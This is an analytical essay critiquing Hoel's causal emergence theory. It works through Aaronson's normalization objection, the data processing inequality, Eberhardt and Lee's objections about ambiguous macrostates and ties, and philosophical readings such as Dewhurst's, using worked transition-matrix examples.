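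If every state at the finest level of physics has exactly one successor and one predecessor, the matrix is weakly symmetric and its effectiveness is 1. Causal emergence over that level, which the most ambitious reading of the theory requires, would then be impossible. Sara Walker of Arizona State University raises this problem in a commentary published with the 2013 paper in the collection by Levin and Adams (2016), in *Mathematics and modeling*. She notes that the examples rely on irreversible logic operations and asks how they fit with physical laws that are local and reversible.

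Hoel considers it an open question whether physics has this property. He adds that it would hold only for a completely isolated system, because any other system is exposed to outside noise. He also says the theory could still help researchers choose a scale when the finest level they can study is noisy. This last point is the safest, but it is more modest, because it concerns which of the available models is best and leaves open whether a macroscale ever has more causal power than fundamental physics.

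### Leaving things out

We can shrink a description by coarse-graining it or by leaving out part of the system, and Hoel counts both as moving to a macroscale. In one example of leaving part out, six of eight states lead to any of the eight with equal probability, and each of the other two leads only to itself. The full chain has an EI of 0.63 bits, while a model that contains only the two stable states has 1 bit.

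Here, merging the noisy states works better than leaving them out. If we keep the two stable states separate and merge the six noisy ones into a third macrostate, the matrix has the rows (3/4, 1/8, 1/8), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and its EI is 1.21 bits. This model also covers the whole system, while the two-state model predicts nothing when the system starts in a noisy state.

A model can also omit whole elements. The modeller may hold an element in one state as a background condition, or let it vary in response to the interventions without including it in the description, which Hoel calls *black-boxing*. As an example of a background condition, suppose a bulb lights only if the switch is up and the fuse is intact. If the experimenter sets the switch and the fuse at random, the bulb lights a quarter of the time, and the mutual information between her settings and the bulb is 0.81 bits. If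 she keeps the fuse intact and sets only the switch at random, it is 1 bit. Hoel suggests that scientists do something similar when they treat a system as isolated or study only a few of its possible states. But the result depends on which background condition the modeller picks. If the fuse is blown, the switch has no effect and the mutual information is zero.

To see how far such choices could go, Hoel took a network of eight elements and grouped some, black-boxed another and fixed the starting state of a third. He also estimated the network's channel capacity with a numerical search that began from millions of random input distributions. Each added kind of choice brought the best EI closer to that capacity. He concludes that, in general, having more ways to build a model brings causal capacity closer to channel capacity, and he prefers this principle to a list of permitted choices. So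 "the scale with the most effective information" has no definite meaning until someone decides which kinds of description to compare.

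## Does the result depend on which interventions are assumed?

At every scale, Hoel assumes an experimenter who sets the system to each of that scale's states equally often. The states differ from scale to scale, so the experiments do too. The most serious objection to causal emergence is that this change of experiment produces the whole gain in effective information (EI), and that grouping the states adds nothing.

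Scott Aaronson raised the objection in June 2017, in the blog post *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*. The proof and most of the figures below apply standard results of information theory to Hoel's definitions. They are not taken from Aaronson or Hoel, but a reader can check the figures with a calculator.

### Two experiments on one chain

In the eight-state chain, the first seven states lead to one another at random, and the eighth always leads to itself. To measure EI at the microscale, the experimenter sets the system to each of the eight states with equal probability, so the eighth state gets 1/8 of the interventions.

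To measure EI at the macroscale, the experimenter tosses a coin. On heads she sets the system to one of the first seven states, picked at random, and on tails she sets it to the eighth. The eighth state gets half of the interventions, and each of the others gets 1/14. In general, if there are m macrostates, each microstate in a group of k has probability 1/(m × k). So equal probabilities for the macrostates usually mean unequal probabilities for the microstates.

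She can run either experiment and record the results at either level of detail. With the coin, the next state is the eighth half of the time and each of the others 1/14 of the time. Each of the first seven states makes a difference of log₂(1/7 ÷ 1/14) = 1 bit, and the eighth makes one of log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 bit, so the microscale record contains 1 bit. With the die, the two macrostates come up 7/8 and 1/8 of the time and each leads to itself, so the macroscale record contains the entropy of those two probabilities, 0.54 bits.

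| Experiment | Weight of each of the first seven states | Weight of the eighth state | Information in the microstates | Information in the macrostates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Coin | 1/14 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Within each experiment, the microstates and macrostates give the same number. Switching from the die to the coin raises it from 0.54 bits to 1 bit. Hoel compares the microstates under the die with the macrostates under the coin and attributes the 0.46-bit difference to the macroscale.

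### Why a summary cannot contain more information

If the experimenter uses the same intervention probabilities at both scales, the macroscale never has more effective information than the microscale, and often has less. This holds for every system. Let X be the present microstate and Y the next microstate, and let U and V be their macrostates. The experimenter may choose any probabilities for X.

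1. Anybody who knows Y can look up its group, V. So V reveals nothing about the intervention that Y did not reveal already, and I(X;V) ≤ I(X;Y).
2. Anybody who knows X can look up U. So U cannot be a better guide to V than X is, and I(U;V) ≤ I(X;V).

It follows that I(U;V) ≤ I(X;Y). This is a case of the *data processing inequality*, which holds that nobody can increase the information that a signal carries about its source by sorting, rounding or summarising the signal. The exact difference between the two sides is

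I(X;Y) − I(U;V) = I(U;Y|V) + I(X;Y|U)

where the vertical bar means "for somebody who already knows". The term I(U;Y|V) is what the exact next microstate reveals about the starting macrostate, beyond what the next macrostate reveals. The term I(X;Y|U) is what the exact starting microstate reveals about the next microstate, beyond what the starting macrostate reveals. Neither can be negative, because extra knowledge cannot increase uncertainty on average.

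We met a loss of the first kind in chain 2, where merging states 10 and 11 cost 0.54 bits. Those bits are I(U;Y|V).

The coin experiment, with its weights of 1/(m × k), is one particular way of picking X. Macroscale EI is I(U;V) under those weights, so

macroscale EI ≤ I(X;Y) under the same weights ≤ C

where C is the microscale's channel capacity, the highest value of I(X;Y) that any weights can achieve. However cleverly we group the states, the macroscale cannot exceed that capacity. And an experimenter who makes the macroscale interventions but records the microstates always learns at least as much as one who records only the macrostates.

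The comparison assumes that both scales cover the same stretch of time. If the modeller also merges time steps, as Hoel and colleagues did with their nine neuron-like elements, the microscale has to run for the number of steps merged into each macroscale step. The argument also applies to a model that leaves out some starting states, since that amounts to giving them a weight of zero.

### Splitting the gain

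Hoel and colleagues divide a change in EI into a gain in effectiveness and a loss of size. The inequality suggests another division, which separates the experiment from the grouping:

- effect of the new weights = I(X;Y) under the macroscale's weights − I(X;Y) under equal weights
- effect of merging = I(U;V) under the macroscale's weights − I(X;Y) under the macroscale's weights

The two effects add up to the change in EI, and the effect of merging is never positive. The figures below give this division, in bits, for systems from the previous sections.

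| System | EI, micro → macro | Microscale under the macroscale's weights | Effect of the new weights | Effect of merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-state chain | 0.54 → 1 | 1 | +0.46 | 0 |
| Eight-state chain with seven different rows | 0.81 → 1 | 1.15 | +0.34 | −0.15 |
| Six perfect AND gates | 2.43 → 3 | 3 | +0.57 | 0 |
| Chain 2, in two pairs | 1 → 0.46 | 1 | 0 | −0.54 |

Hoel used the chain with seven different rows to show that grouping can raise EI even when the grouped states behave differently. But when the coin decides the interventions at both scales, the microscale has 1.15 bits, because the differences among the seven states still provide 0.30 bits whenever the coin lands heads. Grouping then lowers EI by 0.15 bits. It appears to raise EI only because the microscale's official score uses interventions chosen by the die.

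In the AND-gate network, equal weights put each pair of gates in the state 11 a quarter of the time, while the macroscale's weights put it there half of the time. With the macroscale's weights, each pair passes a full bit to the next pair, for a total of 3 bits. An experimenter who knew nothing about macrostates could get the same 3 bits by setting the gates to 11 more often.

### Groups of equal size

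If every macrostate contains the same number of microstates, k, then n = m × k, so the weight 1/(m × k) equals 1/n and the two experiments are identical. The new weights then have no effect, and merging alone cannot raise EI. EI can therefore rise only if the macrostates contain different numbers of microstates.

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) describes a system with eight states in two groups of four, where each state leads at random to one of the four states in its own group. EI is 1 bit at both scales, even though the system seems an ideal case for a coarse description. Hoel then makes each state more and more likely to stay where it is, until no state ever changes. Microscale EI rises to 3 bits while the EI of the two-state description stays at 1 bit, so the gain from coarse-graining is never positive. Hoel finds it counterintuitive that EI shows no emergence even at the start, but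 does not draw the general conclusion that EI cannot show emergence when the groups are equal in size.

Suppose that eight states form two groups and that each state leads at random to a member of its own group. The macroscale always has 1 bit of effective information. The microscale has 1 bit if the groups have four members each, 0.95 if they have five and three, 0.81 if they have six and two, and 0.54 if they have seven and one. Causal emergence therefore ranges from zero to 0.46 bits, although the transition rule is the same each time. In these systems, causal emergence measures how unequal the group sizes are.

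That makes the result sensitive to detail that has no effect on anything. A commenter called Will pointed this out under Aaronson's post. He suggested taking any system with causal emergence and adding a cup of hot tea and a jug of cold milk, with some mixing of the two in each macrostate so that every macrostate has the same number of microstates. The tea and milk do nothing to the rest of the system, but the causal emergence disappears.

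In the eight-state chain, for example, replacing the eighth state with seven variants that lead to one another at random makes EI 1 bit at both scales. A perfect two-position switch has 1 bit of EI and no causal emergence, but splitting one of its positions into seven variants would produce 0.46 bits of causal emergence. The channel capacity is 1 bit in all these cases, because the number of interchangeable copies of an input doesn't affect how much a sender can transmit.

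### Aaronson's objection

Aaronson's example is a variant of Hoel's chain in which the first seven states all lead to state 1 and the eighth stays put. Like Hoel's, it has 0.54 bits of effective information at the microscale and 1 bit at the macroscale. He says the case against reductionism comes down to "a normalization issue". If the probabilities of the macrostates had to follow from those of the microstates, the microscale would always have at least as much effective information, and he sees no good reason to drop that requirement. He adds that someone who knows the microstate can work out the macrostate, but not the other way round.

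His clearest statement of the argument came later, in the comments under the post. He describes two comparisons that would make sense:

- Start from some natural distribution over microstates and derive the probabilities of the macrostates from it.
- Let the experimenter choose whatever distribution over macrostates she likes, and then look at the distribution over microstates that her choice produces.

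The microscale has at least as much effective information as the macroscale, whether or not the experimenter can control the system's state. The die and coin rows of the table show these two cases for the eight-state chain. Aaronson says Hoel uses "an unholy hybrid of the two", because he lets the experimenter control the macrostates but insists on equal weights for the microstates, which would make sense only if she had no control.

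In the same thread, Hoel answered the appeal to the data processing inequality by saying that the inequality concerns messages already received, whereas an intervention is an input. He wrote that choosing inputs is a matter of coding, and that the inequality conflicts with causal emergence no more than it conflicts with Shannon's theorem.

He is right that there is no conflict. Nobody in the exchange disputes the arithmetic, and Hoel agreed that the microscale in Aaronson's example has 1 bit if one intervenes with the macroscale's distribution. But the analogy with coding helps Aaronson as much as Hoel. A good code approaches the capacity of the channel with all its inputs, which here are the microstates. A sender who switches from using all eight inputs equally often to using the eighth half of the time is making better use of the same channel, and its capacity has not changed. Her earlier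 results reflected a poor choice of inputs, so they are little guide to the channel itself.

Some of the commenters tried to defend a more modest claim. One proposed dividing the channel capacity at each scale by log₂ of the number of states. For the eight-state chain, this gives 1/3 at the microscale and 1 at the macroscale. The coarse description scores higher because it transmits one bit with two states, while the fine one uses eight to transmit the same bit. This advantage is real and doesn't depend on running different experiments at the two scales, but it is an advantage in economy, which reductionists have always granted to higher-level descriptions.

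### Why equal weights?

*Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024) repeats Hoel's defence of equal weights, that they make EI depend only on the transition matrix. Researchers still follow his convention of equal weights at each scale, as in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026).

A measure of causal strength should ideally not depend on how often the system visits each state, but weighting interventions equally is not the only way to achieve this. Channel capacity also depends only on the transition matrix. If we used it as the measure, no system would show causal emergence, because the inequality holds for every intervention distribution, including the one that maximizes the information.

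With continuous quantities, "equal weights" does not determine a single distribution. No uniform distribution covers all real numbers, so *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* confines the interventions to an interval of width L. If a variable keeps its value from one step to the next, apart from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, its EI is about 4.6 bits with L = 100 and about 5.6 with L = 200. Each doubling of L adds another bit for each such variable. Widening the interval therefore raises EI more for descriptions with more variables, so a one-variable macroscale can have higher EI than a two-variable microscale at a small L but lower EI at a larger one.

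*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan et al.) also notes that there is no empirical basis for preferring the uniform distribution to others. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2022) points out that some choice of distribution is unavoidable. Saying how necessary a cause is means saying what would have happened without it, which requires probabilities for the alternatives.

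### Potential and actual emergence

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, ask where the weights on the interventions come from. The experimenter supplies them, not the system, and it takes evidence to show that they have any bearing on what the system does.

Eberhardt and Lee use Hoel's comparison with channel capacity to argue against him. Capacity is a normative idea because it sets a standard for how often a sender ought to use each input, and an inexperienced sender may never reach it. They argue that a system's causal capacity likewise shows what its mechanism would achieve under a suitable set of inputs, but whether the system ever receives such inputs is an empirical matter. They conclude that the theory identifies potential rather than actual causal emergence.

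If we leave the eight-state chain alone after it starts in one of the first seven states, it moves among them forever, and its next state does not depend on its present one. If it starts in the eighth state, it stays there. The mutual information between successive states is zero in both cases and at both scales. The 1 bit of macroscale EI appears only if something outside the chain keeps moving it between the first seven states and the eighth.

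Hoel partly answers this objection by suggesting that a system's natural inputs may match a macroscale. Aaronson replied that unknown influences could produce many other distributions, and that there is no reason to single out the one that matches the macroscale.

Suppose nature drives the eight-state chain exactly as Hoel's coin would. The macroscale then has 1 bit, but so does the microscale, because nature's input is a single distribution over microstates and the data processing inequality applies to it. The inequality also applies to any other natural input. The reply can therefore show that a system makes good use of its capacity and that a coarse description captures everything it is doing, but not that the macroscale carries more information than the microscale about what the system actually does. Eberhardt and Lee treat actual emergence as an open empirical question, but it can never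 occur if "emergence" means that the macroscale has more mutual information than the microscale.

A defender of the theory could accept all this and say that causal power was always a matter of potential, just as glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. One referee of Eberhardt and Lee's paper takes roughly this view in a published report. The referee agrees that the macroscale can have more effective information than the microscale only because the interventions at the two scales are incompatible. The referee does not object to this, but says that it restricts the theory to questions about the nature of a mechanism, not about a system's actual activity.

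*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) makes a similar separation mathematically. It treats EI as a property of the mechanism and derives the macroscale's ordinary state probabilities from the microscale's, as Aaronson wanted. The separation seems right, but it does not by itself justify comparing the EI of two scales under different weights.

### Does each scale need its own interventions?

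Hoel's main reply is that Aaronson's supposedly fair comparison leads to absurd conclusions about causation at higher scales. In *A primer on causal emergence*, Hoel returns to the light switch. If the probabilities of "up" and "down" had to follow from equal weights on the microstates, we would need to know how many arrangements of atoms each position allows before we could say how strongly the switch controls the bulb.

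The eight-state chain shows the problem with this. Suppose "up" allowed seven atomic arrangements for every one that "down" allowed. A perfectly working switch would then score 0.54 bits, and at 1,024 arrangements to one it would score about 0.01. Real switches have so many possible arrangements that a difference of this size between the two positions would be far too small to detect, yet it would determine the score. Nobody tests switches this way. Likewise, a doctor comparing two treatments randomises the treatments, not the patients' molecular states, as Hoel says of a tumour trial.

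This is a convincing argument against deriving the macroscale's weights from equal weights on the microstates. It shows that we should be able to measure how strongly a switch controls a bulb without counting atoms. It also answers Aaronson's first comparison, if the natural distribution in that comparison is the uniform one.

It does not answer the second. In that comparison the experimenter puts the switch up in half of the trials and down in the other half, as Hoel wants, and needs no knowledge of the atoms. A colleague with a complete record of the atoms during those trials could work out the switch's position in each one, so her record has at least as much information about the bulb as the switch's position does. Will made the same point when he wrote that the objection does not depend on listing the microstates.

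Hoel rejects this comparison as well. He argues that applying the macroscale's distribution at the microscale treats the microscale as if it were a macroscale, because the weights depend on a grouping that a purely microscopic experimenter would not know. He calls this problem "informational leakage" between the models. He also gives the example of a system with elements A, B, C and D and a macroscale model that leaves out D. Using the same distribution at both scales, he says, would force us to leave D out of the microscale model too, so it would no longer be a microscale.

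The example is weaker than it looks. To run the macroscale trials, an experimenter must either hold D in one state or let it vary. She can record what she did, and a description of the same trials that includes all four elements counts as a microscale description for the purposes of the inequality.

The leakage objection is stronger. Somebody who knows only the list of eight microstates has no reason to set the system to the eighth in half of her trials. Equal weights are a sensible default for her, and the coarse description usefully shows her which states to treat as alternatives when she divides up her trials. In that sense, a gain in EI measures how much better the default works once she has grouped the states. But this is knowledge about how to experiment, and she can apply it to the microstates too, which removes the macroscale's advantage in bits.

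Hoel argues that his critic must "either a) reject the notion of fair comparison or b) accept the possibility" of causal emergence. The critic could instead say that a comparison is fair when both descriptions cover the same experiment. Hoel's position requires that a fair comparison give each description the experiment that suits its own list of states. His case for this is reasonable if the question is how good each model is when a modeller uses it by itself, but much less persuasive if the question is which scale contains the causes, because the answer then depends partly on how many states the modeller has listed.

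In the *Primer* he also accepts that nobody has proved EI to be the unique or best measure of causation. He suggests that a better criticism than Aaronson's would have been to ask whether other measures show the same effect.

### The system's own perspective

Supporters of integrated information theory, an account of consciousness that grew out of Tononi's work, have another reason for equal weights. They describe a system from the "intrinsic perspective", meaning by what its mechanisms can do for the system itself rather than by what an observer has recorded. On this view, all of the system's possible states count, and an outsider's knowledge of how often they occur should not matter.

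Hoel mentions this defence in 2025 but does not rely on it, because it works only for somebody who accepts the theory's postulates, including its analysis of consciousness. Equal weights for a light switch or an economy would need some other justification. Even for a conscious system, the argument seems partly circular. The intrinsic perspective puts equal weights on whichever states exist for the system, microstates or macrostates. We would therefore need to know the right scale before we could apply the rule, but the comparison of scales is supposed to tell us which scale is right.

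Hoel has since accepted that relying on equal weights was a weakness. In *Causal Emergence 2.0* he writes that a theory of causal emergence should not depend on the assumptions behind EI. He still recommends equal weights at each scale, for the reason he gave with the light switch, but he no longer requires them. The new version measures causation differently, and he reports gains at the macroscale even when the macroscale probabilities follow directly from the microscale ones. EI cannot be higher at the macroscale under that condition. Comolatti and Hoel compared more than a dozen measures of causation under different assumptions and found causal emergence in every condition except EI with the observed frequencies of the states, where Aaronson had said there would be none.

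## Is causal emergence a feature of the system or of the model?

Even if we accept equal weights at every scale, the macroscale with the most effective information (EI) could belong to the system or be a product of the method. Eberhardt and Lee describe three formal problems that suggest it is a product of the method, with examples they found by numerical search. The matrices below are different examples of the same kinds of problem, with round entries so that readers can check the figures with a calculator.

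### Macrostates whose members have different effects

Cholesterol in the blood comes in two main forms, HDL and LDL. If raising LDL increases the risk of heart disease and raising HDL lowers it, then the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on how much of the increase is HDL and how much is LDL. Eberhardt and Lee take this example from Spirtes and Scheines, who used the term *ambiguous manipulation* for an intervention that can take several forms with different effects. They suggest that this ambiguity is why medical researchers stopped treating total cholesterol as a cause and turned to its components.

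Hoel removes the ambiguity by stipulating that a macrostate's members are averaged with equal weights, as if every rise in total cholesterol were half HDL and half LDL. This gives a definite number, but other weights would give a different one, and Eberhardt and Lee see no reason to prefer equal weights.

A referee of Eberhardt and Lee's paper explains why this kind of average is worse than most. Averaging over patients who respond differently to the same treatment is fine, but this average mixes different versions of the cause. Causal models assume that it doesn't matter how a cause is set, yet learning how the doctor raised total cholesterol changes what we should expect for the patient's heart.

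Some of their other examples are less convincing. They point out that a room at a given temperature could be in a microstate where a few molecules have most of the energy, which would have unusual effects. But such microstates are so rare that they hardly change an average with equal weights. They also imagine a macrostate with two microstates, one that kills an animal and one that spares it, and object that Hoel's average would leave the animal half dead. The average is a probability, though, so it means that the animal dies in half of the trials. This is correct if the experimenter picks between the microstates at random, but not if they always use the same one.

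Another referee doubts that Hoel's theory would ever produce the cholesterol case, because merging two causes with opposite effects should lower EI, so a search for the highest EI would reject the merger. Eberhardt and Lee agree that the search does not merge very different states, and ask how different two states can be and still be merged. With three states, they found a case in which the absolute differences between the entries of the two merged rows add up to 0.8, out of a possible 2. One of the merged states leads to either of two states with roughly equal probability and seldom to the third, while the other leads to a single state 70% of the time.

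The following "swapping" system has merged rows with the same difference of 0.8:

| Set the system to | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

EI is 0.997 bits if we keep the three states apart and 1 bit if we merge states 1 and 2. If we change 0.7 to 0.71 and 0.3 to 0.29, EI for the three separate states rises to 1.006 bits, and merging no longer increases it. Eberhardt and Lee found a similar sudden switch in their own example. After a small shift in probability, maximising EI no longer merged two states, although they still resembled each other more than either resembled the third. They conclude that maximising EI does not group states by similarity in any intuitive sense.

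This particular merger does little harm, because states 1 and 2 never lead to state 3. Somebody who sets the system to the merged state can be sure that it will stay there, whichever microstate she uses. The same is true of Hoel's eight-state chain with seven different rows, which Eberhardt and Lee also criticise. A "leaking" system is closer to the cholesterol problem:

| Set the system to | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 |
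|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Merging states 1 and 2 raises EI from 0.73 to 0.76 bits. On average, the merged state leads to state 3 in 10% of trials, but this figure is wrong for both microstates, since state 1 never leads there and state 2 does so 20% of the time.

### Grouping before or after two time steps

To get a macroscale model that covers two time steps, we can either group the states and then run the grouped model twice, or run the microscale model twice and then group the states. Eberhardt and Lee argue that both orders should give the same model. In their three-state example the two models differ, because one order keeps all three states apart and the other merges the first two.

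For example, we can change the swapping system so that states 1 and 2 stay put with probability 0.8 and swap with probability 0.2. Over one step, the three separate states have an EI of 1.10 bits, and merging the first two lowers it to 1 bit, so we leave them apart. Over two steps, a system that starts in state 1 is back there with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This makes states 1 and 2 harder to tell apart by their effects, and merging them gives the higher EI.

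| Order | Best description | EI over two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Group first, then run two steps | Three separate states | 0.98 bits |
| Run two steps first, then group | States 1 and 2 merged | 1 bit |

A defender of the theory could reasonably accept this result. Differences inside the pair fade with time, so someone who looks at the system less often needs fewer distinctions. Both descriptions are correct at every time step, and the only disagreement is about which has more EI.

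The leaking system is a more serious problem, because there the order changes the predictions. EI is again higher when states 1 and 2 are merged. If we group first, the merged state loses 10% of its probability to state 3 at each step, or 19% over two steps. If we run the microscale for two steps, starting equally often in state 1 and state 2, the loss is 14%. The error grows with time. After ten steps the grouped model gives a 35% chance that the system is still in state 1 or 2, but the true figure is 61%.

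The error comes from the equal weights inside the macrostate. The experimenter starts the system in states 1 and 2 equally often, but after one step a system that has not leaked is in state 1 seven times out of nine. State 1 does not leak, so the loss in the second step is about 4% rather than 10%. Eberhardt and Lee also trace the problem to these weights, since a conflict arises whenever the system does not settle into the uniform distribution by itself. They report that only very special matrices pass the test.

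A macroscale chosen for its EI may therefore depend on how often someone measures the system. An economist with monthly data and another with yearly data could find different macroscales in the same economy, and neither could use their model to check the other's. Eberhardt and Lee warn that this would support sceptics who think causes in economics and psychology are not objective.

### Ties between groupings

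Several groupings can share the highest EI, and some of these ties are unavoidable. In the swapping system, the best description has two states if states 1 and 2 stay put with probability 0.70 and three if they do so with probability 0.71. At some value in between, both descriptions have an EI of exactly 1 bit. Eberhardt and Lee expect such ties and are not troubled by them, because one description is a coarser version of the other.

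They suspect that ties also occur between groupings of different sizes where neither is a coarser version of the other. For example, a system with five states might have two equally good but entirely different descriptions, one with three macrostates and one with two. They offer neither a proof of this conjecture nor an example of such a system.

Symmetry makes it easy to construct a tie between groupings of the same size. Suppose a system has four states, of which the fourth always stays put. Each of the first three stays put with probability 0.62 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.19. EI is 0.996 bits with all four states separate, 1 bit with the first three merged, and highest, at 1.014 bits, with only two of those three merged. The first three states are interchangeable, so merging 1 with 2, 1 with 3 or 2 with 3 gives the same EI, and nothing in the system favours one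 of these descriptions over the others.

Hoel's 2025 version of the theory scores descriptions differently and breaks ties in favour of the description that keeps the most states. That rule could settle a tie between a description with three macrostates and one with two, but not between two with the same number. Exact ties are probably rare in real systems, but near-ties may be common, and Eberhardt and Lee point out that near-ties would make the result unstable. A small error in measuring the transition matrix could then lead to a very different macroscale.

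They also ask why the theory picks out only one scale beyond the microscale when the sciences find causes at many. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, argue that many systems, even simple ones, have a whole hierarchy of scales that contribute to how they work causally. This is a good answer when one description is a coarser version of another, since both can be levels of the same hierarchy. It is less clear what the answer means for two descriptions when neither is a coarser version of the other.

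### As coarse as the effect allows

Eberhardt and Lee would instead describe a cause as coarsely as possible, provided that every way of bringing it about has the same effect. To predict exactly where a football will cross the goal line, we need a precise description of the kick, but a goalkeeper who only wants to know whether to dive left or right can use a much coarser one. How coarsely we may describe the cause therefore depends on how finely we describe the effect. The two may need different groupings, whereas Hoel always groups them the same way.

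They connect their rule with the philosopher Stephen Yablo's idea that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, with as much detail as the effect requires and no more. One referee found the connection unclear, because a cause can be described in too much detail without being ambiguous. They also accept that requiring exactly the same effect may be too strict, and mention Causal Feature Learning, a method that merges states with very similar effects.

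If the effect of interest is whether the system ends up in state 3, their rule merges states 1 and 2 in the swapping system, where neither leads to state 3, but separates them in the leaking system, where their chances of leading there differ. EI merges them in both. The rule avoids the misleading figure of 10%, but it doesn't give a single scale for the system, because the suitable scale now depends on which effect somebody is interested in. The goalkeeper and someone who needs the ball's exact position can both be right to describe the same kick at different scales.

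Separate groupings are also awkward for a system that acts on itself, because the effect of one step is the cause of the next. If we require one grouping for both causes and effects, the rule becomes a condition called *lumpability*, which requires all the microstates in a group to have the same total probability of moving into each group. The grouped model then gives the right probabilities for any number of steps.

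*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* puts this condition in a more general form. It uses category theory, the mathematics of structures and of the mappings that preserve them. Its *closure* condition requires that, for every state x,

group(evolve(x)) = evolve′(group(x))

where evolve is the microscale's rule of change and evolve′ is the macroscale's. We should get the same answer whether we let the system change and then summarise it, or summarise it and then let the summary change. If the condition holds for one step, and the macroscale's rule combines steps in the same way as the microscale's, it holds for any finite number of steps. When closure fails, the *closure defect* measures the largest mismatch between the two sides. Merging states 1 and 2 has a defect of zero in the swapping system. In the leaking system, the grouped model gives state 3 a probability of 0.1 when the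 true value is 0 or 0.2, so the defect in that probability is 0.1.

A grouping can satisfy closure without being emergent. Merging all of a system's states into one, for example, satisfies closure perfectly but leaves no effective information (EI). Hoel makes a similar point, though since 2025 he has discarded groupings that fail a closure-like check. In the category-theoretic framework, emergence requires a permitted grouping that does more than relabel the states and improves a chosen attribute, such as EI. The paper describes recent work that also requires macrostates to predict microstates to a set accuracy, which limits how much detail a search for high EI can discard.

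A closure requirement would rule out the bad merger in the leaking system, but it would not fix the other two problems. The swapping system satisfies closure, yet EI still favours three states when measured over one step and two states when measured over two. All three tied groupings in the four-state example also satisfy closure. The paper notes that several groupings may reach the maximum, and it calls emergence observer-dependent in the sense that a judgement depends on the grouping and the attribute being compared. Once those are fixed, the judgement is no longer a matter of opinion.

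### Dewhurst's reading

Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, came to a similar view from philosophy. He distinguishes *ontological* emergence, in which genuinely new properties exist at a higher level, from *epistemic* emergence, in which a higher-level description gives us better explanations or predictions, given what we can know. Hoel's talk of causal power suggests ontological emergence, but Dewhurst argues that EI supports only the epistemic kind.

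His first reason is that EI measures how reliably an intervention predicts what happens next. This puts it in the interventionist tradition, which the philosopher James Woodward developed more as an account of how scientists find and use causes than of what causes ultimately are. Higher EI at a macroscale would then show that we have a better causal explanation at that scale. Showing that the macroscale has new causal powers would take a further argument.

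His second reason applies even if interventions do reveal causal powers. The macroscale supervenes on the microscale, so changing a system's macrostate always changes its microstate too. Philosophers call an intervention *fat-handed* when it affects more than its target, and on this view every macro-intervention is fat-handed. If intervening on the macroscale increased causal power, there would have to be a matching increase at the microscale, because the same intervention acts on both scales.

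The calculation in the previous section supports his view, because the microscale shows at least as large a gain when the experimenter applies the macroscale's interventions to it.

Dewhurst still thinks Hoel has found something valuable, which he explains using Daniel Dennett's notion of *real patterns*. In James Ladyman and Don Ross's version, a pattern is real if it supports predictions from some physically possible point of view, and if it captures, more efficiently than a list of every detail, something about the world that an observer with that point of view would otherwise miss. Whether a pattern meets this standard is an objective matter, so real patterns are not just conveniences. But someone who could track every microstate could in principle make the same predictions without them. Dewhurst proposes treating Hoel's measure as a way of finding such patterns.

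This seems to me the most defensible reading of the original theory, with two reservations. First, the word "epistemic" makes the pattern sound more dependent on us than it is. The first seven states of Hoel's chain have the same effects whether or not anybody knows it. The ranking of descriptions by EI does depend on the modeller, since it can change with the time step, the list of microstates and the kinds of grouping allowed. Second, EI is an unreliable detector of real patterns, because irrelevant detail can cancel a gain in EI without making the coarse description less useful or economical.

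Dewhurst thinks Hoel might accept an explanatory reading, because Hoel has written that his theory is compatible with other theories in which truly new laws appear at higher scales. In 2025, though, Hoel still made a stronger claim, that even when a macroscale is reducible, its gain in causal strength is by definition irreducible. A gain is a difference between two scores, so it cannot be found in the microscale's score alone. The same is true of every comparison between two descriptions, including a comparison of their lengths, and a reductionist can accept that some descriptions are shorter.

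### If the microscale is reversible

Causal emergence cannot occur over a microscale in which every state has exactly one successor and one predecessor, as we saw with symmetric systems. The laws of classical mechanics are reversible in this way, and the finest level of physics may be too.

A different measure does not avoid the problem. Comolatti and Hoel found causal emergence with other measures when the microscale is noisy, and Hoel accepts that in his 2025 theory, too, it vanishes when the microscale is reversible. This fits his view of macroscales as error-correcting codes, because a reversible microscale has no errors for them to correct.

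His main reply is that the systems that scientists study are open to their surroundings. We can test this with his eight-state chain by building it into a larger system that is perfectly reversible. We number the first seven states 0 to 6 and add a dial whose seven positions are also numbered 0 to 6. At each step, if the chain is in one of the first seven states, it moves forward by the number on the dial, starting again from 0 after 6. If it is in the eighth state, it stays there. The dial never moves.

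The chain and the dial together have 8 × 7 = 56 states. Each state has one successor and one predecessor, so EI is log₂ 56 = 5.81 bits and no grouping can raise it. If we leave the dial out of the description and suppose that its position is random, each of the first seven states leads to any of the seven with probability 1/7. This is the transition matrix of Hoel's original chain, so merging the seven states raises EI as before. The chain alone therefore shows causal emergence, although the chain and the dial together do not.

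Both sides can use this example. Hoel can say that a real experimenter always faces many dials she cannot see, so the noise in her model is a fact about the system she studies. A reductionist can say that the noise came only from her ignorance of the dial, because the emergence disappears when she includes the dial in her model.

Noise can also come from the person who intervenes. *Causal Geometry* (2020) compares a continuous dimmer with an on/off switch. If the errors in setting the dimmer and in its effect are small, the dimmer has more than the switch's 1 bit of EI, because it gives more control. As the errors grow, the switch comes to have more EI, because the dimmer's middle settings become useless. So the best description of the same dimmer could differ between two people if one sets it more precisely.

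Hoel has three further replies to the suggestion that all noise merely reflects our ignorance. One is that chaotic systems could amplify even a small amount of true randomness, if physics contains any. This is fair, but it makes causal emergence over fundamental physics depend on whether physics does contain true randomness, which is unsettled.

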